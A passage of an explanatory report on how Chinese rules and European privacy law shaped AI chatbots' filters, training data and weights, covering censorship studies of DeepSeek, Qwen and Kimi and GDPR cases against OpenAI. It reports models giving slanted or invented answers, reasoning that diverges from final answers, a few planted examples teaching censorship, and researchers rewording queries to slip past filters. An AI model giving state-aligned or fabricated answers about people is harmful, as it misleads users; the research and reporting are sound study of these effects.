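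The researchers also reworded the blocked queries and added instructions about how to word the answers. This got every query past the input and output filters, and the queries that had triggered output filters now produced relevant answers. So for those queries, the companies had controlled what users saw without removing the model's knowledge or its tendency to share it.

On other questions the model itself seems to have refused. Ablove and colleagues recorded 57 short refusals, 36 of them from DeepSeek, that arrived as normal answers with no sign of a filter. One of the questions was what happened during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign that led to famine. The researchers attribute these refusals to training, but a system prompt could also have caused them, and the recorded traffic would not show that.

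A model can also give the official version without refusing. When *Controlling information in the age of AI* asked three Chinese chatbots about the legitimacy of the one-party state, they replied with the government's wording. A study of blocks will miss such answers because they show no sign of a block. Ablove and colleagues' main measurements did not cover slanted answers or trained refusals, so their counts are a minimum for political restriction as a whole.

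### Why training alone falls short

Ablove and colleagues argue that a company facing strict enforcement can't rely on training alone, because training doesn't guarantee how a model will behave. The training data are too large to clear of everything prohibited, and even a model trained on fully cleared data could make up something prohibited in reply to a harmless question. Users can also get past a trained model's refusals through prompting.

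The researchers' own recordings support the point about uncertainty, since queries that drew a trained refusal did so in only three of five runs on average. When they asked Qwen in simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had been dismissed, one answer called it a normal rotation of officials and the other four mentioned reports of an extramarital affair. A regulator who objected to mention of those reports would not be satisfied with a model that left them out in one run of five.

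This argument works best for input filters, which stopped the same queries every time. Filters aren't dependable against a determined user either, since the researchers got past them, but they do stop ordinary users who ask ordinary questions. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance may also have used filters for the simpler reason that they had already spent years building moderation systems for other products and could adapt them. The study documents where the filters sit, but the companies' reasons for putting them there are an inference.

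The study has no measurements from before the Chinese rules on generative AI, so it can't separate their effect from that of older internet rules. The current national standard took effect in November 2025, so it can't explain filters that were already in place that March. Still, blocking the name of the country's leader probably has a legal or political motive, since general safety concerns would not explain it.

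The companies also applied these filters to users outside China. The researchers accessed the services from the United States, and in February 2025 they had found the same blocking methods when using public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

### Do newer versions still work this way?

The models in the study date from early 2025, and the companies have since replaced them. The services were already changing then. Ablove and colleagues mention that Baidu-Chat began to offer DeepSeek's models, and they warn that the leaks they relied on may not last.

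By late 2026, DeepSeek had not fully stopped its chatbot from showing text and then deleting it. Fortune (2025) had described the chatbot typing out an answer about the Tiananmen massacre before removing it. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) recorded the same behaviour in a small test on November 17, 2026, after a question in Spanish about whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. The model's visible reasoning mentioned 29 search results, and it had begun to summarise articles about closed accounts. Then all the text vanished, and the page displayed an offer to talk about something else. One question on one night shows that DeepSeek still deletes text after the model has started writing, but not how often.

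Other recent evidence comes from APIs, often from researchers studying something else. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, tested models on companies' annual reports. Moonshot's own API rejected 20 of the questions to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk". The same model answered all 20 when Spörer sent identical requests through an intermediary. This is strong evidence that a filter on Moonshot's API, not the weights, caused the rejections.

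The rejected questions were purely financial. Eight were about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi, and two were about Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions the Hong Kong protests. Six were about Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. Three DeepSeek models also rejected questions about Kweichow Moutai, with the same "Content Exists Risk" error that *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) recorded from DeepSeek's API in early 2025.

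In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), researchers gave models up to 1,024 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia at once for a guessing game. The APIs of two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, rejected the longest prompts. The researchers repeatedly split the text and traced the rejections to three paragraphs, about Taiwanese navy frigates, a purged Chinese intellectual and a Hong Kong activist. Moonshot's filter was less predictable than the input filters of 2025. It let one prompt through twice and then blocked it ten times in a row, which a fixed word list would not do.

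*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) gives the best indication of how much a filter contributes. The researchers asked models to write social media posts based on 50 factual claims critical of China, each in four versions. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of these 200 prompts before Kimi K3 could respond. Overall, Kimi produced a post that kept the claim intact for 24% of the prompts, compared with 88% for uncontroversial political claims. If the 24% covers all 200 prompts, about 48 succeeded and roughly 100 passed the filter but still did not produce the requested post. The visible filter therefore accounts for only about a third of the failures.

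DeepSeek V4 Flash had an even larger drop, from 96% to 18%, although Quelle and colleagues reported such API blocks only for Moonshot. They caution that their test can't generally separate the effects of training from those of filtering. But filters on a company's servers can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues found that even open-weight models refused requests about China more often.

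## Did China's rules also change training data and weights?

When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it elsewhere, it runs without the company's system prompt and filters, so any political restrictions that remain in its answers must come from the weights. Researchers have found such restrictions in several Chinese models, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1, but it is much harder to show that China's rules caused them.

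### What a downloaded DeepSeek model answers

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out its working before it answers. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected questions that R1 censors but American models do not treat as harmful.

They started from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, archived by China Digital Times, a media organisation that monitors Chinese censorship. From these they derived 96 categories of sensitive subjects. They gathered questions on these subjects from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They dropped every question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe and, of the rest, kept only those that R1 censored. This left 10,030 questions in English.

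That total is the number of such questions the researchers found, so it doesn't measure how often R1 censors. To measure that, they had another model write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories. R1 censored all 30 in 66 categories. Even on the Great Leap Forward, one of the less restricted subjects, it censored two thirds of the questions.

R1 explicitly refused to answer in only 2.7% of the 10,030 cases. In the other 97.3%, it skipped its usual reasoning and produced a stock statement favourable to China. When the researchers asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it answered that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come. A test that counted only refusals would therefore have missed nearly all of the censorship.

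The researchers also translated the questions, and R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. But it censored only direct questions. It summarised and translated the archived articles without any sign of censorship.

These results help explain the 36 short refusals that Ablove and colleagues recorded from DeepSeek's live service with no sign of a filter. R1 behaves much the same way without DeepSeek's system prompt, so training is a more likely cause than the prompt.

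### Different depths under the same law

Naseh and colleagues also asked other Chinese models the 10,030 questions. One was DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model on which R1 builds, which they accessed through Microsoft's cloud service rather than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek had also released six smaller models made by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers.

| Model | Developer | Share of the 10,030 questions censored |
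|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 100%, because the researchers selected the questions this way |
| V3 | DeepSeek | 13.4% |
| Six models distilled from R1 | DeepSeek | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| QwQ-32B, run locally | Alibaba | 0.13%, counting only clear refusals |

The selection of questions exaggerates the contrast with R1. But R1 did almost as badly on the fresh questions, so selection can't explain most of the gap.

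All these models came out while the Interim Measures were in force, so the law did not lead developers to restrict the same layer. QwQ-32B hardly ever refused when the researchers ran it themselves but was much stricter on Alibaba's own website, so Alibaba had evidently placed most of the restriction in the wrapper. Developers may see less need to restrict a downloadable model because the Interim Measures regulate services offered to the public. That would explain QwQ-32B and the distilled models, but not R1.

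### Which stage of training?

V3 shares R1's pretraining but produces the stock statements much less often. This suggests that most of R1's stock statements came from its later training, since gaps or slant in the pretraining text should have affected both models about equally. DeepSeek has not published the training examples that would settle this.

Very little training would have been enough to teach a model to censor. Naseh and colleagues added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a small Qwen model on the mixture. With 30 censored answers, the model censored 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With only ten, it censored 82%, or 98.5% when all ten used the same refusal sentence. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed, so standard capability tests would not have revealed the addition, but the censorship also spread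 to other political subjects.

DeepSeek's own distilled models, made with about 800,000 examples, showed almost no censorship. Given the results of this experiment, the small models would probably have learned to give stock answers about China if even a modest number of those examples had contained them. The few censored answers they did give mostly concerned the Tiananmen massacre, and the researchers think it plausible that some censored examples had slipped into the set.

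Retraining can also remove restrictions. Perplexity, an American AI search company, post-trained R1's published weights to produce R1 1776, a version meant to answer the questions that R1 avoided. It identified about 300 censored topics and built a training set of 40,000 prompts in several languages. The *R1 1776* model card describes a test on more than 1,000 further examples, in which people and language models looked for evasive or sanitised answers. eWeek reported one comparison in which Perplexity asked both models how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 repeated China's claim to Taiwan and made no forecast, while R1 1776 discussed possible Chinese retaliation against American companies.

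Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 questions to R1 1776 and found no censored answers, but the new answers were not always reliable. The researchers had also found a way to make the original R1 reason about most of the questions and then answer them, and they compared 600 of those answers with R1 1776's. Two OpenAI models judged which answers were more accurate. One preferred the original R1's answer in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%. In one example, R1 1776 called the dissident Qin Yongmin a student leader of the 1989 protests, which the judge marked as false. The judges chose between pairs of answers and did not count errors, but their preferences suggest that Perplexity's training made the model willing to answer without making it better informed.

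Perplexity removed the restriction in R1 1776 by changing only the weights, which confirms that the restriction was in the weights. This does not show which stage of training put it there, because later training can override behavior learned at any earlier stage.

### Reasoning that does not reach the answer

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* compares R1's reasoning with its final answers. The researchers used DeepSeek's API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics that had each appeared in at least one article censored in China. For 12 topics, the API returned an error or nothing. For the others, the reasoning contained at least one of the topic's keywords, but in 72 cases the final answer contained none. This never happened with 20 control topics, such as global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

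To find out what was missing from R1's answers, the researchers gave R1's reasoning to V3 and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have written. On specific events, R1's actual answers tended to lack words such as "transparency", "oversight" and "law". On general issues, they contained more words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

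The word counts are weak evidence, since V3 also has political restrictions and "innovation" is an ordinary word. The 72 off-topic answers are more striking, but the study cannot show which layer caused them, because an output filter could have produced the same result. The downloaded R1 also behaved differently, usually giving a stock statement without any reasoning before it. The short topic labels may have prompted a different response than the direct questions in *R1dacted*, or the API may have added something that the download lacks.

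### Regulation, language, market or data?

Even a restriction known to be in the weights might have a cause other than regulation. Chinese developers work with different text and customers than American ones, and often with less computing power. Pan and Xu (2026) tried to tell these influences apart in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*.

The researchers put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in 100 separate conversations with nearly every model. The questions covered events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually.

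In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also wrote shorter answers, even excluding refusals.

Some answers were wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers missed the key facts completely, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models graded. A model might invent such a biography because its developer trained it to avoid the real one, or because Liu's name hardly appears in its training text after decades of censorship on the Chinese internet.

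If gaps in Chinese text were the main cause of refusals, the models should have answered much more freely in English. Chinese and American models both refused less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between the two groups of models. This test is useful but not conclusive, because what a model learns from Chinese text can also affect its English answers.

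Customers' tastes or a lack of resources should affect harmless questions as well as sensitive ones, so Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions on subjects that Baidu's censored search engine covers openly. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. A general shortage of skill or money is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The timing is also loosely consistent with an effect of regulation. The ChatGLM version in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less than the three Chinese models released afterwards. But ChatGLM is a single model from a different developer, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins could explain its openness. A stronger test would compare one developer's models from before and after August 2023.

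Pan and Xu also cite a report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that special teams from the regulator audited Chinese models, concentrating on politically sensitive questions. A developer that expects such an audit has a reason to prepare its model for it. But Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. They also queried the models through APIs, so their percentages may reflect the combined effects of filters, system prompts and weights.

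Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models are just cautious about politics in general. They gave the models the same requests in different settings, changing only the place names and the word for the government. Chinese models refused 86.1% of requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in foreign democracies and 28.5% of those set in invented places. General caution would have produced similar rates in all three settings.

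The models' pattern of refusals also resembles Chinese censorship. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but concentrate on posts that could lead to collective action. Across all settings, the Chinese models refused 23.6% of requests to express support for the government, but 53.7% of requests to organise others in support of it. Commercial motives do not easily explain refusing to help with a lawful pro-government rally.

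Two results in Liu and colleagues make a purely regulatory explanation less convincing, though. American models refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others, and China's rules can't be the direct cause of that. Perhaps the American models had learned that organising in China is dangerous for the user. The Chinese models' extra sensitivity to China was also about 42 percentage points smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the language that matters most to a Chinese regulator. This was partly because the models more often evaded requests in Chinese without refusing them.

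The researchers offer three possible explanations but can't tell them apart. Developers may make their models refuse too much because they are unsure what the regulator will punish. Training against other kinds of harm may also have affected how the models handle politics. Or the training data, including any state media in it, may have biased the models.

### From refusing to reframing

A model can stop refusing without becoming more open. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues studied nine open-weight models that describe images, seven of them Chinese. They collected 200 pictures on politically sensitive subjects and asked the models about them in Chinese and English. In some tests they named the subject without showing a picture. Two language models judged all 21,708 answers, recording separately whether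 each was a refusal and whether it was "state-aligned", meaning that it favoured the Chinese government's version over the documented facts.

Some models described a column of tanks in Beijing as a "military parade", or a detention facility in Xinjiang as a vocational training centre. A search for words such as "sorry" or "cannot" would not find these answers.

The sharpest change appeared across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, which came out between August 2024 and November 2025.

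| Model | Refused | Gave a state-aligned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

The newer models are somewhat larger, and the last has a different architecture. The newer models also write about four times as much as the first, which gives them more room to add an official phrase. With only four models, the trend narrowly misses statistical significance. The absolute rates are probably too low, because three human experts who checked 200 answers found many state-aligned ones that the judges had missed.

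Chinese rules are one possible reason for the shift. The national standard limits refusals of harmless questions about China, so a model that answers with the official version does better than one that declines. But the standard took effect only in November 2025, when the last of the four models came out. Developers could have used the earlier draft to prepare, though Yang and colleagues have no evidence of what Alibaba intended.

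They also looked for signs of other causes. Chinese models gave state-aligned answers for 18.4% of the sensitive pictures and 3.5% of the less sensitive ones, compared with 5.9% and 0.4% for the two non-Chinese models. The gap was wider on sensitive subjects, as in the study by Pan and Xu, but language mattered much more than in that study. State-aligned answers were nearly three times as common in Chinese as in English, and every model showed a difference between the languages, including the American and French ones. Chinese training text could explain this pattern at least as well as deliberate post-training.

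The studies differ in how much they can reveal about layers, mainly because of how the researchers reached the models.

| Study | Access to the models | Separates weights from the company's filter? | Separates pretraining from post-training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | Published weights | Yes | Partly, by comparing R1 with V3 |
| *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* | DeepSeek's API | No | No |
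| Pan and Xu | APIs | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Mostly companies' services, plus two open-weight models | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Published weights | Yes | No |

### State media in everyone's training data

Chinese government influence can also reach models whose developers have never had to follow a Chinese rule. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this influence in six studies.

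The researchers started with text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected: about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. In the first study, they searched for long matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese documents but about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached nearly 24%.

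Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other websites had copied or quoted the rest, so a developer who blocked official sources would still keep most of this material.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models could complete distinctive phrases from state media when given the first ten words. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of Chinese web text in general. The state media phrases were therefore probably in the training data.

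The third study tested how such text affects a model by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on state-scripted news, followed by ordinary post-training in English. After training on 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other news from state-controlled media and general Chinese web text had the same effect, but a weaker one. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

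This is the best evidence for cause and effect in the six studies, because the researchers controlled the training text. They say they don't know how closely their experiment resembles the training of commercial models, which are much larger and learn from far more varied material.

The fourth study tested commercial products for the same effect, using identical questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers about China without knowing which language each prompt was in, and judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, their choices were no better than chance. The pattern was similar for GPT-4o and two Claude models when language models were used to judge the answers. The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese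 question-and-answer sites, and the pattern held.

The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with the newest models available at publication and got the same results.

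The Chinese government had already shaped some of the web text that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta collected, so its influence on their models did not come from the companies complying with China's rules. The researchers believe this influence has so far been unintentional, but they worry that governments will now try to use it on purpose.

Chinese developers can use the same text, so a pro-government answer from Qwen or DeepSeek does not by itself prove that the company trained the model to give it. Official rules may strengthen the effect, because removing prohibited criticism from the data, as the national standard requires, increases state media's share of what remains.

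Frequent refusals point more strongly to deliberate post-training than favourable descriptions of the Communist Party do, as does R1's tendency to skip its reasoning on sensitive subjects. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o refused none of the questions in the study by Pan and Xu, even though Waight and colleagues found that models from both families had memorised state-media phrases. Exposure to official text therefore seems to affect what a model says about the Party without making it refuse questions.

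### The regulator's account of "Clear and Bright"

The regulator has made the most direct statement that a Chinese company changed its training data under official pressure. From April to July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China ran a campaign against AI abuse, part of a series called "Clear and Bright". According to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025), the first phase removed more than 960,000 pieces of illegal content, closed nearly 3,700 accounts and dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. The campaign's targets included face-swapping, voice cloning and poor labelling of AI-generated content, so these totals are weak evidence about how chatbots answer political questions.

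The regulator's report on the campaign in Beijing, which Pan and Xu quote, credits BaiChuan with having "stopped using questionable data sources" and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages. BaiChuan developed the model that refused most often in Pan and Xu's study. The report also says that companies such as 360 strengthened their filtering by improving the models they use to recognise and block politically sensitive and pornographic material.

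The report therefore documents changes to two layers, training data and filters. It is limited as evidence because the regulator was describing the success of its own campaign. The stated purpose of BaiChuan's change was to make its data compliant and legal, which could refer to copyright or personal information as well as politics. The campaign also can't explain BaiChuan's 60% refusal rate, because the model that Pan and Xu tested dates from 2023.

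The campaigns have continued. Digital Policy Alert's *China* records that on July 6, 2026, the regulator announced the first results of an investigation involving Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiyu and DeepSeek. OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), an automatically generated summary of a nationwide campaign, reports that more than 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps were removed or penalised. It says the major platforms improved their AI content moderation, which is a filter.

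## What did privacy law change?

European privacy law has mainly changed the training data for later models and the filters on what users see. In the best-known cases against OpenAI, there is no documented instance of the company correcting a fact about one person in an existing model's weights. People have a legal right to such corrections, but legislators designed that right for records a company can look up and edit.

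### Rights without a record

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, requires companies to keep information about identifiable people accurate and gives those people rights over it. A bank employee could find a false record of a fraud conviction under a customer's name, show it to her and correct it, but a language model's weights contain no such entry.

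| Right | What Lindqvist could ask of her bank | Why it is hard to apply to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of the data about her and their source | Nobody can list everything the model might produce about her, and its answers vary |
| Correction (Article 16) | The right entry in place of the wrong one | The numbers that make "convicted" likely after her name also affect countless other sentences |
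| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion of the entry | Deleting the false web pages from the training data leaves the trained model as it was |
| Objection (Article 21) | An end to certain uses of her data | It works before training, but afterwards it raises the same problem as erasure |

Training data are easier to handle because a company can search them for a name. The rights to erasure and objection have exceptions, for example to protect freedom of expression, so a company can sometimes lawfully refuse a request.

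### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. The Garante cited the breach and doubts about OpenAI's legal basis, transparency and age checks, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on online marketing. OpenAI then suspended access from Italy, a change to access control that left the model the same for everyone else.

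The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* set nine conditions for lifting the ban, and OpenAI had to meet seven of them by April 30. Some, such as a clearer privacy notice, changed no layer. Another, an age gate for Italian users, was a form of access control. Two others concerned training data. OpenAI had to let people object to training on data about them obtained from third parties, and let users object to training on their own chats.

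The third condition came closest to requiring a change to the weights. OpenAI had to offer a tool for correcting personal data "processed incorrectly in the generation of contents" or, if the technology did not allow correction, for erasing the data. The authority did not specify where the erasure had to happen. If OpenAI can't correct a fact in the weights, it probably can't cleanly erase it from them either, so this fallback makes most sense if blocking the output counts as erasure.

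ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April. The law firm Lewis Silkin reported that European users could now switch off training on their conversations, and that Italian users had to confirm they were over 13 and, if minors, had their parents' consent. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* also lists an online opt-out form and new privacy notices. The regulator very likely caused these changes, given its order and deadline. They affected access and future training data, but there is no record of a change to the existing weights.

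### A fine that did not survive

The Italian investigation continued after ChatGPT's return. In December 2024, the authority announced a €15 million fine, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described as the first GDPR fine for generative AI. The authority had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. It also found that OpenAI had failed to report a data breach and lacked age checks.

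Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites. OpenAI could have done both without changing any layer of ChatGPT.

A court in Rome annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026, because the Italian authority had no power to make it. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) answers mainly to the authority of that base's country. Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision. The judge held that the pending case should have moved to the Irish commission at that point.

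The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026), published just after the judgment, describes the annulled decision as the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe.

### "Block, but not correct"

In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb tested the right to correction by complaining to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI's 'hallucinations'* (Meyer, 2024) identified him as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and the company replied that correction was impossible. It said it could filter or block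 data on certain prompts, such as his name, but only by blocking everything about him.

This account comes from OpenAI's opponent, and OpenAI had not responded to Meyer's request for comment when his article appeared. If it is accurate, OpenAI was offering a crude filter instead of changing the weights. A more precise filter could have removed only the wrong date, so the reported answer reflects OpenAI's tools in 2024 more than the limits of filtering.

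noyb also complained that OpenAI had failed to disclose what data it held on Schrems or where they came from. Its lawyer Maartje de Graaf argued that a company can at least keep records of its training data, and that a system that can't produce accurate results shouldn't generate data about individuals. On her view, technical difficulty is no excuse. Taken literally, this would require OpenAI either to make its answers about people reliable or to stop giving them.

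In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint, described in its *AI hallucinations* (2025). Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, had asked ChatGPT who he was. The chatbot answered that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*. It correctly gave the number and gender of his children and the name of his home town.

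ChatGPT seems to have invented the crime it attributed to Holmen, whereas the accusation against Lindqvist came from false web pages. If the training data contained no false page about Holmen, cleaning it would not have helped him.

The Law Society of Ireland reports that OpenAI later updated its model to correct the story, but noyb did not accept that this settled the complaint. It is unclear which layer changed. "Updated its model" suggests new weights, but a web search could have had the same effect by giving the old model accurate articles to summarise. By October 2026, the complaint was with the Irish regulator, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*.

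### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It would begin an answer, then stop, delete the text and display "I'm unable to produce a response", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. The same thing happened with the names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

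OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It then confirmed that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it fixed the problem. Mind Matters quotes a TechCrunch report in which OpenAI attributed the flag to "internal privacy tools" but gave no further detail. OpenAI declined to comment on whether a right-to-be-forgotten request was involved.

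Even without a full explanation from OpenAI, the evidence points fairly clearly to an output filter in the ChatGPT apps. Willison (2024), a software developer, noted that the problem affected only the apps and not the API. Answers also broke off partway, and OpenAI mentioned a tool. The model could evidently still produce the names.

The reason for the other names has to be inferred. Willison pointed out that many of them belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. ChatGPT had made false statements about Hood, an Australian mayor, and Turley, a law professor, accused it of inventing a sexual harassment scandal about him. The Garante, the Italian authority that set the conditions for ChatGPT's return, had a Guido Scorza on its board, according to its order.

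But past complaints don't explain the whole list. In reporters' tests recorded in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT had no trouble writing "Mark Walters", the name of a man who had sued OpenAI for defamation. The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI cites Zittrain's work, but the names of other authors cited there caused no error. Turley told reporters that he had never sued the company. When The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* appeared, the fix for "David Mayer" had not unblocked the other names, and OpenAI had not explained why they were blocked.

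The episode also shows a drawback of the crude method that OpenAI had reportedly described to Schrems. Several people are called David Mayer, and the filter stopped ChatGPT from discussing any of them.

### What happens to a removal request now

Anyone, with or without an account, can ask OpenAI to keep personal data out of ChatGPT's answers. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, applicants fill in a form in its privacy portal, link to chats that contain the data, explain why the data are inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate, and prove their identity. OpenAI then weighs applicants' privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest.

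Lindqvist would have a good case but would need evidence. OpenAI warns that it can't independently investigate disputed facts, but it gives weight to authoritative sources such as court decisions, so an official certificate showing no convictions would help her. Her profession might weaken her case, because OpenAI also considers whether information helps users assess professional services, and patients would want to know if a surgeon had really been convicted of fraud.

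If OpenAI granted her request, it would promise only to stop the accusation from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. The company does not mention retraining, unlearning or deletion from training data in this procedure. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) adds that the company considers requests to correct or remove inaccurate output in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". These pages therefore do not establish that granting a request ever changes the weights.

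A filter is the more likely method. A web search can bring the false story back regardless of what the weights contain, so OpenAI needs some control outside the weights to keep its promise. The blocked names show that it had such a tool in 2024.

The offer's wording also seems to have narrowed. In 2024, The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism* described a form for removing personal data from OpenAI's "models or products", but the current form covers "ChatGPT responses". Companies that use OpenAI's models through the API might therefore still receive the accusation, just as the API could still produce the blocked names.

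### Changes before and during training

Privacy measures also act further inside the product. OpenAI (2025) lists them by stage in an August overview. Before training, the company runs Privacy Filter over the text it has collected. This tool, built on OpenAI's own language models, finds and masks details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. OpenAI designed it to distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private individual's contact details.

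Masking should make it harder for a later model to learn someone's phone number. It might not help Lindqvist, since a news article about a criminal trial looks like public information even when it names the wrong person.

OpenAI also changes the weights for privacy reasons. It trains its models to refuse requests for private information, even when that information is available online, and post-trains them to repeat less of their training data. These changes affect how the models behave towards people in general, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI has corrected what a model learned about any particular person.

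The overview doesn't show which of these steps the law caused. OpenAI presents them as its own design choices, and it has other reasons to avoid a chatbot that gives out home addresses. The law's role is clearer for the right to object. The Italian order made OpenAI stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data and choose between consent and "legitimate interests", a ground that allows processing without consent if the company's reasons outweigh the effects on people. OpenAI now relies on legitimate interests for the personal information in its training data, and the GDPR gives people a right to object to processing on that ground.

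In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its language model on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe. The regulator raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June. According to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta then gave users longer notice and a simpler objection form, and updated its training data filters and output filters. The new start date for training was May 27, 2025.

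Before that date, a German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. The court refused in summary proceedings, finding that Meta could probably rely on legitimate interests. Meta therefore included European users' public posts unless the user objected in time.

LinkedIn made deeper cuts to its plan to start training on European members' data in November 2025. After the Data Protection Commission's review, it used fewer kinds of data from a shorter period and added filters to avoid sensitive material from certain pages and groups, including trade union content. In its *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025), the commission stressed that it had not approved the training or found it compliant. It simply saw no need to intervene further at that point.

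The latest change concerns AI agents, programs that can act for a user in other services such as email. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents or similar tools could read. Those messages include text from people who never agreed to an agent's involvement and probably don't know of it. On December 4, 2026, the Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* that the companies, which it did not name, had committed not to train on such messages.

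In each of these cases, the regulator intervened before training began, when data could be left out without changing an existing model. The evidence that the regulator caused the changes is good, because it describes a plan, an objection and a revised plan. But it is reporting its own successes, and outsiders can't inspect the training data to check them. It also gives no measure of how the changes affected the finished models.

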